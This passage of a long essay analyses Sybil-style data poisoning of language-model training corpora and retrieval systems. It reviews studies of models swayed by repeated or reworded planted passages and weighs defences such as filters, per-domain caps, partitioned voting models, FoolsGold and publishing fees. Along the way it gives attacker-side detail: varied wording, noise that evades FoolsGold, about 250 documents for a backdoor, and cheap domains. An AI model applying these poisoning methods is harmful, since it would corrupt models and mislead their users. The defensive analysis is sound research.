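So a model can learn something like a track record, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best guide to whom to believe. But an attacker can build a track record too. A site that mostly reprints accurate news would usually agree with the majority, which might make the model more likely to believe its occasional lies. The majority is also only a count of texts, and the additional texts in the experiment named no author or publisher, so Sybils could have supplied them. It is uncertain how much of this happens in pretraining, because the model needed about ten passes over the data for the preference to reach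 its full strength, and Li, Cao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a model trained from scratch.

### Agreement in a prompt

A chatbot that searches the web puts the pages it finds into its prompt, and its parameters do not change. Because it processes all the pages together, it can in principle take into account that two of them have the same author or the same wording, which the training program cannot do.

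Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models use this information. They gave 13 open models from 2024 and early 2025 pairs of tables that contradicted each other about a person, building or event, and asked which value was right. The subjects were invented so that the models could not use what they had learned in training. The researchers then measured how much naming fictional sources for the tables changed the probability of each answer. All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users.

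The researchers then set one table from a government agency against a false majority or a repeated claim from social media, in three versions:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

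For an ideal reader, the first two versions carry the same information, that two users agree. In the third, one user repeats himself, which should change nothing. The models' answers depended far more on the amount of text than on the number of sources. A second table made all 13 models switch from the government's version to the social media version, even if it came from the same user as the first. Naming a second user without repeating the table did not make them switch.

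Telling the models to weigh the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original did without the repetition. Together with an instruction about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to about 9.6 in tests that set a government table against one without a source. The model kept nearly three quarters of its preference for the government, and the training carried over to kinds of source it had not included.

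Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers without reasoning step by step. Newer systems that reason before they answer may do better, but this would need to be tested. The trained model has also learned to ignore only the simplest kind of repetition, a table that appears twice word for word, whereas a Sybil attacker would vary the wording.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, measured how much varied wording helps an attacker. They call a set of fake passages polymorphic if they all support the same false answer in different words. For each question, they gave a model ten passages, with six supporting the false answer, two supporting the right one and two serving as filler. The main comparison covered 500 questions and one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

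| The model's response | Six near-identical copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied passages led the model to the attacker's answer nearly six times as often as copies did. With copies, however, the model gave the right answer even less often than with varied passages. On a larger set of questions without any planted passages, it was right about 45% of the time. So an attacker can use copies to stop a chatbot from answering correctly, but needs to vary the wording to make it repeat a particular claim.

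These results seem to conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, in which a single exact repetition was enough to reverse a model's answer. Both experiments tested Qwen2.5-72B, so the difference probably comes from the set-ups. Schuster and colleagues allowed only two answers, so any move away from the truth counted as a move towards the lie. In Lee and Kim's experiment, the model could also decline to answer or say something else, and when shown copies it usually did one or the other. No experiment has yet varied the wording and the number of named sources together, so it remains unclear whether models treat varied passages as separate sources or are more easily led by text that looks natural.

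The six passages in that test reached the model automatically. Lee and Kim also ran a more realistic version in which the planted passages had to compete with 21 million Wikipedia passages for a place among the ten. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave the attacker's answer to 15% to 22% of the questions, compared with about 1% without planted passages. The planted passages still had an advantage, because they went straight into the list of candidates for the final ranking.

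Filters for near-copies don't catch varied passages. When Lee and Kim flagged sets whose passages shared at least 60% of their words, they caught all the copies and none of the varied sets, which shared 27% on average. Dolma 3's deduplication would almost certainly miss the varied passages too, because it requires an 80% overlap in sequences of words, which is harder to reach than the same overlap in single words.

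A filter can instead compare meaning by turning each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With a similarity threshold of 0.95, this caught 85.8% of the varied sets and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs, and raising it to 0.99 caught only 2%. Even a 1.8% error rate produces many false flags in a large corpus. A thousand honest pages on one topic form about 500,000 pairs, and the filter would flag roughly 9,000 of them.

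## Can training limit the influence of any one source?

Filters that look for coordinated pages miss many of them, especially when each page has its own wording. A developer could instead assume that some bad pages will enter the corpus and limit how much any one source can influence the model. Fault-tolerant networks similarly give correct results without identifying the corrupt machines, as long as those machines stay below a certain share of the network.

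### Caps and weights for domains

Suppose a developer gives each domain a total weight in training equal to the square root of its number of pages. A domain with 10,000 pages then weighs 100. If its owner spreads the same pages over 100 domains, each has 100 pages and weighs 10, so together they weigh 1,000. With 10,000 domains of one page each, the total weight is 10,000, the same as without the rule.

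Other formulas have the same problem. Let $w(n)$ be the weight of a domain with $n$ pages. If weight grows more slowly than volume, the weight per page, $w(n)/n$, falls as $n$ rises. An owner who divides $n$ pages equally among $k$ domains then gets

$$k\,w\!\left(\frac{n}{k}\right) = n \cdot \frac{w(n/k)}{n/k} \;\ge\; n \cdot \frac{w(n)}{n} = w(n)$$

So the attacker never loses by splitting his pages among more domains, and he gains whenever the smaller domains have a higher weight per page. If the weight per page rose with volume, he would gain by merging his domains instead. The number of domains is irrelevant only if the weight per page is constant, but then ten times as many pages have ten times the weight, as in training without any rule.

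The same inequality applies to a hard cap. With a limit of 100 pages per domain, the owner of 10,000 pages keeps only 100 if they are all on one domain, but keeps all of them if they are spread evenly over 100 domains. The cap still helps, because the owner now needs 100 domains instead of one, but how much depends on how hard domains are to get. If the developer applies the cap to each full host name, such as blog.example.com, the owner can add subdomains for free. If the developer applies it to each registered domain, thousands of unrelated bloggers on the same hosting service have to share one 100-page limit.

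Planted comments also get around a cap, since each one counts towards the allowance of the site that hosts it. A cap of 100 pages per domain would hardly hinder a backdoor either, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would fit on three domains.

Open corpora do not seem to limit how much text any one domain can supply. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, reviews how developers select pages and notes that their quality signals are based only on the text. The exceptions he lists are blocklists of domains and collections that start from links on social networks. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, leaves any limit to its users, and keeps each document's address so that they can cap or down-weight the largest hosts. A cap would matter in this corpus, because eight hosts supply 33.4% of the tokens in its web pages,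 and a single host supplies 9.3% from less than 0.1% of the documents.

General web corpora are much less concentrated. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the largest domain in C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, supplies less than 0.05% of it. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, and 14.7 million with fewer. A cap of 1,000 documents would affect about one domain in 800, and an attacker could keep each of his sites under the cap. He would know the limit because developers of open corpora publish their tools. Graf and colleagues think attackers could use these tools to refine their methods.

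Some selection methods increase the influence of individual domains. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes an earlier method that selects whole domains and raised The Guardian's share of the data from 0.12% to 1.12%. Ostendorff proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each host, score them, and then fully crawl the hosts with the best samples. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. But the scores measure how useful a text looks for training, so a well-written propaganda site would probably score well enough to be crawled in full.

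### Separate models that vote

A developer can also limit each document to a small part of the final system. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked out such a method for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. It has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training item into a number, which assigns the item to one of $k$ groups. The number depends only on the item itself, so an attacker cannot move honest items by adding his own.
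2. The developer trains $k$ models separately, one on each group.
3. When a new input arrives, every model votes on the category, and the category with the most votes wins.

An added item enters only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. If the winning category has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe, apart from a small correction for ties, against this many added or removed items:

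$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose 1,001 models vote 700 to 301. Half the margin is 199.5, so 199 poisoned items cannot change the result. Even if each one flips a vote, the count is 501 to 500, though a 200th could reverse the result. Changing an existing item counts twice, as a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different group.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the poisoned items contain. It also covers backdoors that need planted training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by splitting the data into smaller pieces and training several models on each.

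In practice an attacker would need far more items than the guarantee assumes. The guarantee supposes that a single bad item can take over a model, but Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents even for their smallest models. If each model in the vote required that many, flipping 200 votes would take around 50,000 documents.

Counting documents isn't enough against a large operation, however. Each of 1,001 groups would receive about 15,000 of the Pravda network's 15 million articles. A developer could instead hash the domain name, so that all pages from one domain go to the same model. The network's 88 websites could then change at most 88 votes, well within the tolerance of 199.

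Grouping by domain protects the vote only if domains are scarce, because an attacker with enough of them can reach as many models as he likes. If he knows the hash function, he can choose 200 domain names that fall into 200 different groups and overturn a vote of 700 to 301. If the developer keeps the function secret, some of the attacker's domains will share a group or land on models that already vote his way, so he needs about 340. He can also reach many groups without owning any domains by posting comments on other people's sites.

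Grouping by domain also makes the honest part of the corpus less useful. All of English Wikipedia would go to one model, and the other 1,000 would be trained without it. In *RefinedGAW*, half the tokens from web pages come from 37 hosts, so at most 37 models would receive that half.

Both ways of grouping work worst on obscure subjects, where planted pages are most dangerous. If only 50 honest pages discuss a subject, at least 951 of the 1,001 models were trained on no honest pages about it. Their votes are guesses, so the margin may be small or accidental, and a smaller margin gives a weaker guarantee. A vote of 520 to 481 tolerates only 19 poisoned items. The guarantee also protects whatever answer the honest data would have produced, even if that answer is wrong.

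### What the voting method would cost a language model

Dividing the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's mix among 1,001 models leaves each with 5.9 billion, about half of what Souly and colleagues' smallest models were trained on. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 300 million parameters. Training all 1,001 would take only about a thousandth of the computation needed to train one model with 300 billion parameters on the whole corpus, because each model is small and trains on little text. But answering a question with all 1,001 would take about as much computation as with the large model, and the answers would almost certainly be much worse. To replace each small model with a large one trained on as much text as Dolma 3 contains, a developer would need a thousand times as much text and a thousand times the computation needed to train one large model.

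This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to answer correctly, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among separate models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. In Levine and Feizi's results, protection fell sharply on harder tasks. For at least half of the test images, their method guaranteed the result against more than 500 added training images when reading handwritten digits, but against only nine when recognising objects in small colour photographs.

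Text generation adds a further difficulty because a model produces many tokens, each of which depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to handle this. The models vote on each token, and all of them must vote before any starts on the next. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but models may express the same meaning in different words, which splits the votes and weakens the guarantee.

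Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish changing an answer from forcing a particular one. In a 700 to 301 vote, an attacker can replace the winner by flipping 200 votes. To make the models choose a third answer that none of them currently gives, the attacker has to flip at least 350. This distinction matters for text because changing the opening word may do no harm, while forcing a dangerous instruction would.

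The largest test used 50,000 examples of requests paired with the software tools that answer them, divided into 500 groups of 100. A separate copy of a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on each group. The copies then voted on which tool to call, and the vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the median request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote pick a wrong tool, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 voters. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although running them in parallel on enough processors would bring it back down.

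The method also made an actual attack less successful. Ghitu and Wicker trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, and let an attacker manipulate 10% of the pairs to make the models mention certain names, such as Tesla. For one model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time with ordinary training and 5.7% of the time when 20 separately trained copies voted.

All 500 copies in the larger test started from the same pretrained model, and so did the 20 copies of each model in the other test. A backdoor planted in the web text used to pretrain that model would be in every copy, and all of them could vote for the attacker's answer. The guarantee covers only the later stages of training, where developers usually choose the data themselves. Nobody seems to have published a version for pretraining, when anonymous web pages enter the training data.

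### Sybils in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the parameters. The server then averages the updates, weighting each by the number of examples the participant reports. Researchers consider Sybils a threat here because one person can register many devices. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as a way to amplify poisoning.

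*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows that two fake participants can be enough to corrupt a shared model. Ten honest participants each held images of a different handwritten digit, and the fake participants held images of the digit 1 labeled as 7. One fake made the model read 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and two raised that to 96.2%. Although the two fakes were a small minority of the twelve participants, they outnumbered the only honest one with any 1s. An attacker may be able to influence what a model learns about a contested claim on the web in the same way, since the attacker only has to compete with the pages on that subject. Fung and colleagues add that participants can easily inflate their weight by copying their own data, which is the same weakness that proportional weights have.

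A common defence replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot shift far, such as the median. Suppose three honest participants propose changing a parameter by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two fakes propose 9. The average is 3.72, but the median is 0.3. With four fakes, the median is 9. Two other methods also rely on an honest majority: the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest proposals before averaging, and Krum, which picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours. In Douceur's terms, all three tolerate only a limited share of faulty identities, and an attacker can exceed that limit by registering more.

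Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested these rules on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. Ten simulated hospitals trained it on real records, alongside fakes that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing:

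| How the server combines updates | 5 fakes, 10 honest | 10 fakes, 10 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

The first four rules broke down when the fakes were only half of the participants. The fakes all pursued the same wrong goal, while the honest hospitals had different patients and sent more varied updates.

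Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, uses this difference. The server adds up each participant's updates so far and compares the directions of the totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A participant's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else, rescaled so that the largest weight is 1. FoolsGold reduces the penalty for an honest participant that happens to resemble a fake, because the fake usually resembles other fakes even more.

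Suppose each of 990 fakes has a similarity of 0.99 to another fake, and each of ten honest participants has a highest similarity of 0.2 to anyone else. After rescaling, each fake weighs 0.0125 and each honest participant weighs 1, so the fakes still have more total weight, about 12.4 to 10. FoolsGold therefore ends by setting very low weights to zero. It withstood an attack by 990 fakes against ten honest participants only when it included this step. Unlike Krum, it needs no estimate of how many participants are fake, and a larger group of fakes gives it more evidence. It works worst against a single attacker, because that attacker resembles no other participant.

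An attacker can disguise the resemblance between fake participants' updates. Fung and colleagues considered two fakes that add equal and opposite noise, so their updates look different but the noise cancels when the server adds them up. FoolsGold can resist this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. In their test, this worked when the server compared fewer than a tenth of the parameters, but with only a hundredth, honest participants began to look like colluders.

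Tertulino and colleagues found a worse failure. When each of five fakes added strong random noise, the fakes became less alike than the honest hospitals, whose updates all reflected the same medicine. FoolsGold reduced the honest hospitals' weight until, by the 26th round of training, the fakes had all of it. The model's score fell to 0.464. Their version of FoolsGold left out the step that compares only important parameters, so the original might have done better. FoolsGold did withstand fakes with weaker noise, and Krum withstood the noisy fakes that defeated FoolsGold, but an attacker who knows which defence the server uses can adjust the noise to get past it.

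Newer attacks also make the fakes' data harder to recognise. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 participants, including 20 malicious ones who each added five fakes. The attackers took correctly labelled images of the digit 7 and altered them until training on them moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on 1s labelled as 7s. Someone who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong. But the fakes still push the model towards a common target, so their updates resemble one another, and FoolsGold looks for this resemblance. The server in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm averages the updates, weighted by data size, without comparing them.

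### Could similar influence reveal coordinated pages?

Every web page also produces an update when a model trains on it. A developer could compute these updates and look for groups of pages that push the model in the same direction. This might catch pages that text filters miss, because reworded versions of a false claim must still have the same effect on the model for the attack to work.

However, FoolsGold's assumption that honest participants differ is much weaker for web pages. Thousands of independent pages teach a model that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a rule that gave them less weight for agreeing would lose good evidence. If an attacker spread a few varied pages over many subjects, those pages might look more independent than the honest pages on any one subject, as the noisy fakes did among the hospitals.

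FoolsGold also observes each participant over many rounds, so a pattern can emerge from noisy updates. A web page usually appears in training once or a few times, so the developer would have to add up the updates from all pages on a domain. An attacker could then spread his pages over more domains. He could also put the false claim in a long page about something else, for example as a comment on a blog post.

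Comparing every page's update with every other's would also take a lot of computation. The 3.15 billion web pages in Dolma 3's final mix form about five billion billion pairs, and each update contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. A developer could shorten the updates and compare only likely matches, but would still have to decide which matches are innocent.

A narrower search looks more practical. If a model gives a suspicious answer about an obscure subject, a developer could look for the pages that pushed it most strongly towards that answer and check whether their sites have anything else in common, such as an owner or a registration date. Investigators would use the similarity only to decide where to look, and would need other information to establish who wrote the pages.

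## Would it help to make publishing or inclusion costly?

A cap on pages per domain fails if an attacker can get domains as easily as he can write pages. A developer could respond by making sure that owners have to spend money or some other resource on every domain, account or page. Computer scientists proposed this for junk e-mail ten years before Douceur described the Sybil attack, and the debate that followed shows why it is difficult.

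### From junk mail to Bitcoin

To deter junk mail, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that the sender's computer should have to compute a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address. They did not want to charge money because a note to a friend should not cost as much as a stamp. A pricing function is moderately hard to compute but easy to check, and computing a thousand answers takes about a thousand times as much work as computing one.

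Their simplest example uses square roots in modular arithmetic. The message determines a number $x$, and the sender has to find a number $y$ such that

$$y^2 \equiv x \pmod{p}$$

where $p$ is a large prime. If $p$ is 23 and $x$ is 13, then 6 is an answer, because 36 divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. With a prime of 1,024 bits, every known way of finding one takes about a thousand or more.

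Dwork and Naor made exceptions for honest people who send a lot of mail. The organisers of a conference could pay a trusted agent, who would use a secret shortcut to do the required computations quickly. Recipients could also keep a list of friends and mailing lists whose messages they accept without any computation. Both exceptions require somebody to know who the sender is.

Adam Back proposed a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work. It uses the kind of hash puzzle that Douceur later considered as a test of identities. The sender joins the recipient's address, the date and a number into one string, and keeps changing the number until the string's hash starts with enough zero bits. Finding a hash that starts with $n$ zero bits takes $2^n$ attempts on average, or about a million for $n = 20$.

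The puzzle in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) includes the recipient's address, so the answer can't be used to write to anyone else, and the date, so the answer expires. The recipient keeps a list of recent answers so that nobody can use one twice. A determined attacker could still spend a year computing answers that are all valid on the same day. To prevent this, the puzzle could include something that nobody knows in advance, such as the week's winning lottery numbers. Back also lists proposals to use Hashcash against floods of documents on Freenet, a network for anonymous publishing, and floods of posts on Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. Both problems are similar to that of planted web text.

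Bitcoin, the digital currency that Satoshi Nakamoto presented in 2008, uses the same kind of puzzle to get its participants to agree on one record of payments. Anyone can join under any number of names, so the network ignores the number of names and follows the record that took the most computation to produce. One machine does no more computation under 10,000 names than under one, so the extra names give its owner no more influence. A critic on a cryptography mailing list objected that criminals control farms of 100,000 hijacked computers or more. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, replied that honest participants only need more computing power together than any single attacker has.

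In each of these systems, a valid answer proves that someone used computing time, but not that each answer came from a different person. Back notes that one client can easily pose as several, and Douceur showed that an attacker with n times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as n participants. Bitcoin avoids the problem because it never needs to count people. A training corpus could copy this by weighting each page according to the computation attached to it, but then whoever used the most computation would have the most influence over the model.

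### A puzzle heavy enough to stop spammers

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate e-mails a day, excluding mailing lists. They then worked out how hard an e-mail puzzle would have to be to stop spammers in two situations.

Laurie and Clayton considered two situations. In the first, spammers buy their own computers. Each computer costs about \$1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another \$1 a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return. At that price the spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each computer, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds per message to deny him that profit. In the second, spammers have hijacked a million computers and pay nothing for them. To keep spam down to 1% of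 honest mail, the puzzle must limit each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, so it has to take 346 seconds per message.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers who send more than that in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |

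The limit of 2,000 is 33 times average honest use, but spammers would buy fast computers while honest people would use whatever they own. Even the best puzzles of the time ran four times as fast on some machines as on others, which reduces the margin to a factor of 8. The last row comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending mail, so an hourly limit is more realistic. By that measure, the puzzles would hinder 5% to 13% of customers. Charging money would not have been easier on honest senders. In slides from May 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per e-mail would add up to \$91 billion a year.

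Back objected that the paper left out systems that require proof of work only between people who have not corresponded before. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) answered that he and Clayton had wanted to test pure proof of work, and that the alternatives might change the result but would add many complications.

In the fullest reply, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu (2007) accepted that requiring the same amount of computing from everybody would fail. He proposed requiring a lot from newcomers and known spammers and little from senders with a good record. In his simulation, senders spent an average of 349 seconds of computing on each spam message and 52 on each honest one. That meets Laurie and Clayton's stricter target for spammers, although sending 60 honest messages a day would still take 52 minutes of computing. The simulation assumes that software catches 99% of spam, the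 top of the range that vendors claimed. A filter that good would remove nearly all spam without proof-of-work.

Liu's scheme also needs somebody to recognise spam after it arrives. E-mail users can do that because they read their mail and most spam is obvious. Hardly anyone reads a training corpus, and a planted comment about a face cream looks much like an honest one.

### Making newcomers pay

If participants can get new names for free, they can escape a bad reputation by changing names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects an online community. Players meet at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get 0. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everybody can see what each name has done before.

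When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can get new names for free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players treat newcomers badly often enough that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", and give the example of eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average score is about 0.95 points per round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does substantially better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

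An entry fee could replace this mistreatment, but the players may not be equally rich. Suppose a dollar is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. Cheating a cooperator gains 1 extra point, so the fee must be at least \$100 to deter the rich player from cheating and rejoining under a new name. A poor player who stays for ten rounds can expect about 10 points in total, so he will not pay \$100 to join. If the fee is \$9, the poor player joins, but the rich one can cheat in every round and buy a new name each time. A state agency and a hobby blogger probably differ more in wealth than these two players do.

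A developer could give pages from a website little weight until the site is a few years old. An attacker would then have to register domains early and keep paying for them, or buy old ones. The rule would also give little weight to a local newspaper founded last year, even though it may be the only honest source on recent events in its town.

### What it costs to publish now

Whether a cost deters an attacker depends on what he stands to gain. Margolin and Levine, in *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack*, compare the value of the attacker's goal, $V$, with the cost of one identity, $C$. For each system and goal there is a critical value $k$, and the attack is worthwhile only if

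$$\frac{V}{C} > k$$

So an attack may not be worth carrying out even where nobody can prevent it. In a corpus, $k$ is roughly the number of separate payments that the attack requires. Publishers already pay for several things, at approximately these prices:

| Cost | Approximate price | What one payment covers |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name ending in .com | \$10 to \$15 a year | Any number of pages and subdomains |
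| Hosting for a small site | Free, or a few dollars a month | Thousands of pages |
| An account checked by phone | A few cents to a few dollars | Comments until the site closes the account |
| A site's age | Each year's domain fee, and the wait | Any number of pages |

These payments hardly depend on how much anyone publishes. An attacker who wants the 250 planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor can put them all on one domain. If one in eighty of the pages survived curation, the average for Dolma 3, the attacker would need 20,000 pages, but the domain would still cost about \$12. So $k$ is 1, and the attack is worthwhile for anyone who values the backdoor at more than \$12 plus a small hosting fee. A cap of 100 pages per domain raises $k$ to 3 and the price to \$36.

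For a contested claim, the number of domains matters more. If 1,000 honest pages discuss a subject and the developer allows 100 pages per domain, the attacker needs more than ten domains to outnumber them, which costs over \$120. The cap raises the attacker's total cost by making him pay the fee for each extra domain, but the combination still favours him, because he can fill every domain to the limit and pay 12 cents per page, while a blogger with 20 pages pays 60 cents.

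### A price on each comment

Comments on other people's pages avoid the domain fee altogether, so a charge on each comment might seem to close that gap. Graf and colleagues put the chance that a comment planted on a random page reaches the corpus at 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 surviving documents therefore has to make this many attempts:

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

A charge of \$5.20 for each attempt would make the attack cost \$1 million. Honest commenters would pay the same charge, so someone who posts five comments a week would spend about \$1,350 a year.

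Even this calculation overstates what the charge would cost an attacker, because most of the 190,000 pages have no comment box, and he would owe nothing when his software tried them. Where a page does take comments, about 4% of the planted ones survive, so he has to post only about 6,300. For those to cost him \$1 million, the charge would have to be nearly \$160 per comment, which no honest person would pay.

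A hash puzzle would do even less. If every comment required the 346-second puzzle that Laurie and Clayton calculated for e-mail, the 6,300 comments would take 25 days on one computer, or six hours on a hundred. A puzzle limits volume, which spammers depend on because each message earns them a fraction of a cent. Planting a backdoor takes only a few thousand comments, fewer than a busy spammer's computer sends in a day.

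A million dollars might stop a cosmetics company or a person with a grudge, but it is less clear that it would stop a government. The leaked plans of Russia's Social Design Agency included some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and a fee of \$5.20 per page would have come to about \$1 million. The same fee would have cost publishers \$33 million for the 6.35 million pages from British public media that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb, and \$16 billion for the 3.15 billion web pages in Dolma 3's final mix.

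Honest publishers also have less reason to pay than honest senders of e-mail had. Someone who writes to a friend wants the friend to get the message, so they would probably accept a small cost. A blogger gains almost nothing when a language model trains on her pages, so even a small fee for inclusion might make her drop out. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products does gain from inclusion, so a fee would remove publishers with no stake in the model's answers and keep those with one.

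### Charging for the name instead of the text

Until recently, a person had to write any text that was published, so a paragraph was a rough proof of work. Sunday Riley needed employees to invent personas and write reviews. Forty differently worded pages about a face cream took somebody several days. A chatbot can now write a page for less than a cent and reword it forty times for less than a dollar. Text is no longer good evidence of effort, so a developer who wants effort to count has to look for other evidence of it.

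One option is to charge for each text, with the effects on honest writers described above. The other is to charge for each name under which people publish. An honest author needs only one name however much she writes, while a Sybil attacker needs many, so the attacker pays more. This works only if the developer also limits what one name can do. Otherwise the attacker could buy one name and publish 15 million articles under it. The Pravda network comes close to this with its 88 websites.

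Levine and colleagues argue that the charge also has to recur. They warn that a test of computing power mostly imposes a one-time cost, even when the network repeats it, because the attacker can reuse the hardware he bought. Domain fees recur, but Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and Dolma 3 drew on 104 of them. A page that the crawler fetched once can enter every later corpus that uses that snapshot, even if its domain no longer exists. An attacker can register a hundred domains for about \$1,200, wait for the crawler to visit, and let them lapse after a year. In a peer-to-peer network with recurring fees, his fake identities would disappear when he stopped paying.

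A developer could restore the recurring cost by checking, just before training, which domains still have the same owner and dropping the pages of the rest. The attacker would then have to pay every year until training starts. The check would also remove the archives of closed newspapers and dead bloggers from the training data. It would miss some changes of ownership, because registration records often hide the owner's name and an attacker could buy a lapsed domain and put the old pages back.

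### Deposits

A developer could ask each site for a deposit and keep it if the site turned out to contain planted text. Honest publishers would get their money back, which could spare them most of the cost. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds as an alternative to entry fees but prefer fees, because a bond requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, and people on the internet often distrust authorities. A training corpus already has a central authority, its developer.

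Suppose that the deposit is $D$ and that tying up the money costs a share $r$ of it each year. Let $q$ be the chance that the developer catches an attacker's site in a year, and $e$ the chance that he wrongly condemns an honest one. The expected yearly costs are

$$\text{attacker: } (r+q)\,D \qquad\qquad \text{honest publisher: } (r+e)\,D$$

With a deposit of \$100, $r$ at 5% and $e$ at 1%, an honest publisher pays \$6 a year on average. If the developer catches half of all attackers, an attacker pays \$55 per site. If he catches only one in twenty, the attacker pays \$10, only \$4 more than the honest publisher. How well a deposit deters attackers therefore depends on the developer's ability to recognise planted text, which he lacks. The developer would also gain financially from finding fault, and on contested political subjects he would be fining people for what they wrote.

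An attacker can also limit his losses by risking only some of his sites. The same problem arises in blockchain networks whose participants put up deposits and lose them if they cheat. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both attacks in which some of the cheat's identities stay out and attacks in which several take part. Their theorem concerns those networks and not the web, but a site owner could likewise plant text on ten of his hundred sites, lose at most ten deposits, and use the other ninety next time.

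### Paying to crawl

Since 2025, the proposals that have attracted the most commercial interest have AI companies pay publishers, rather than publishers pay to be included. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries the traffic of a large share of websites, began a trial called Pay per Crawl, which lets site owners charge AI companies for each page their crawlers fetch. That September, a group of publishers and technology companies announced Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets sites publish similar terms in a form that crawlers can process.

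These schemes are designed to pay writers, not to stop Sybil attacks, and they could make attacks easier. An attacker wants his pages crawled, so he sets his price at zero, while newspapers that need the income charge for theirs. If a developer does not pay, the newspapers' pages drop out of the training data and the attacker's stay. Li and colleagues attribute a similar shift in FineWeb to publishers blocking crawlers. If the developer pays every site its asking price, attackers can charge too and might profit from their fake pages.

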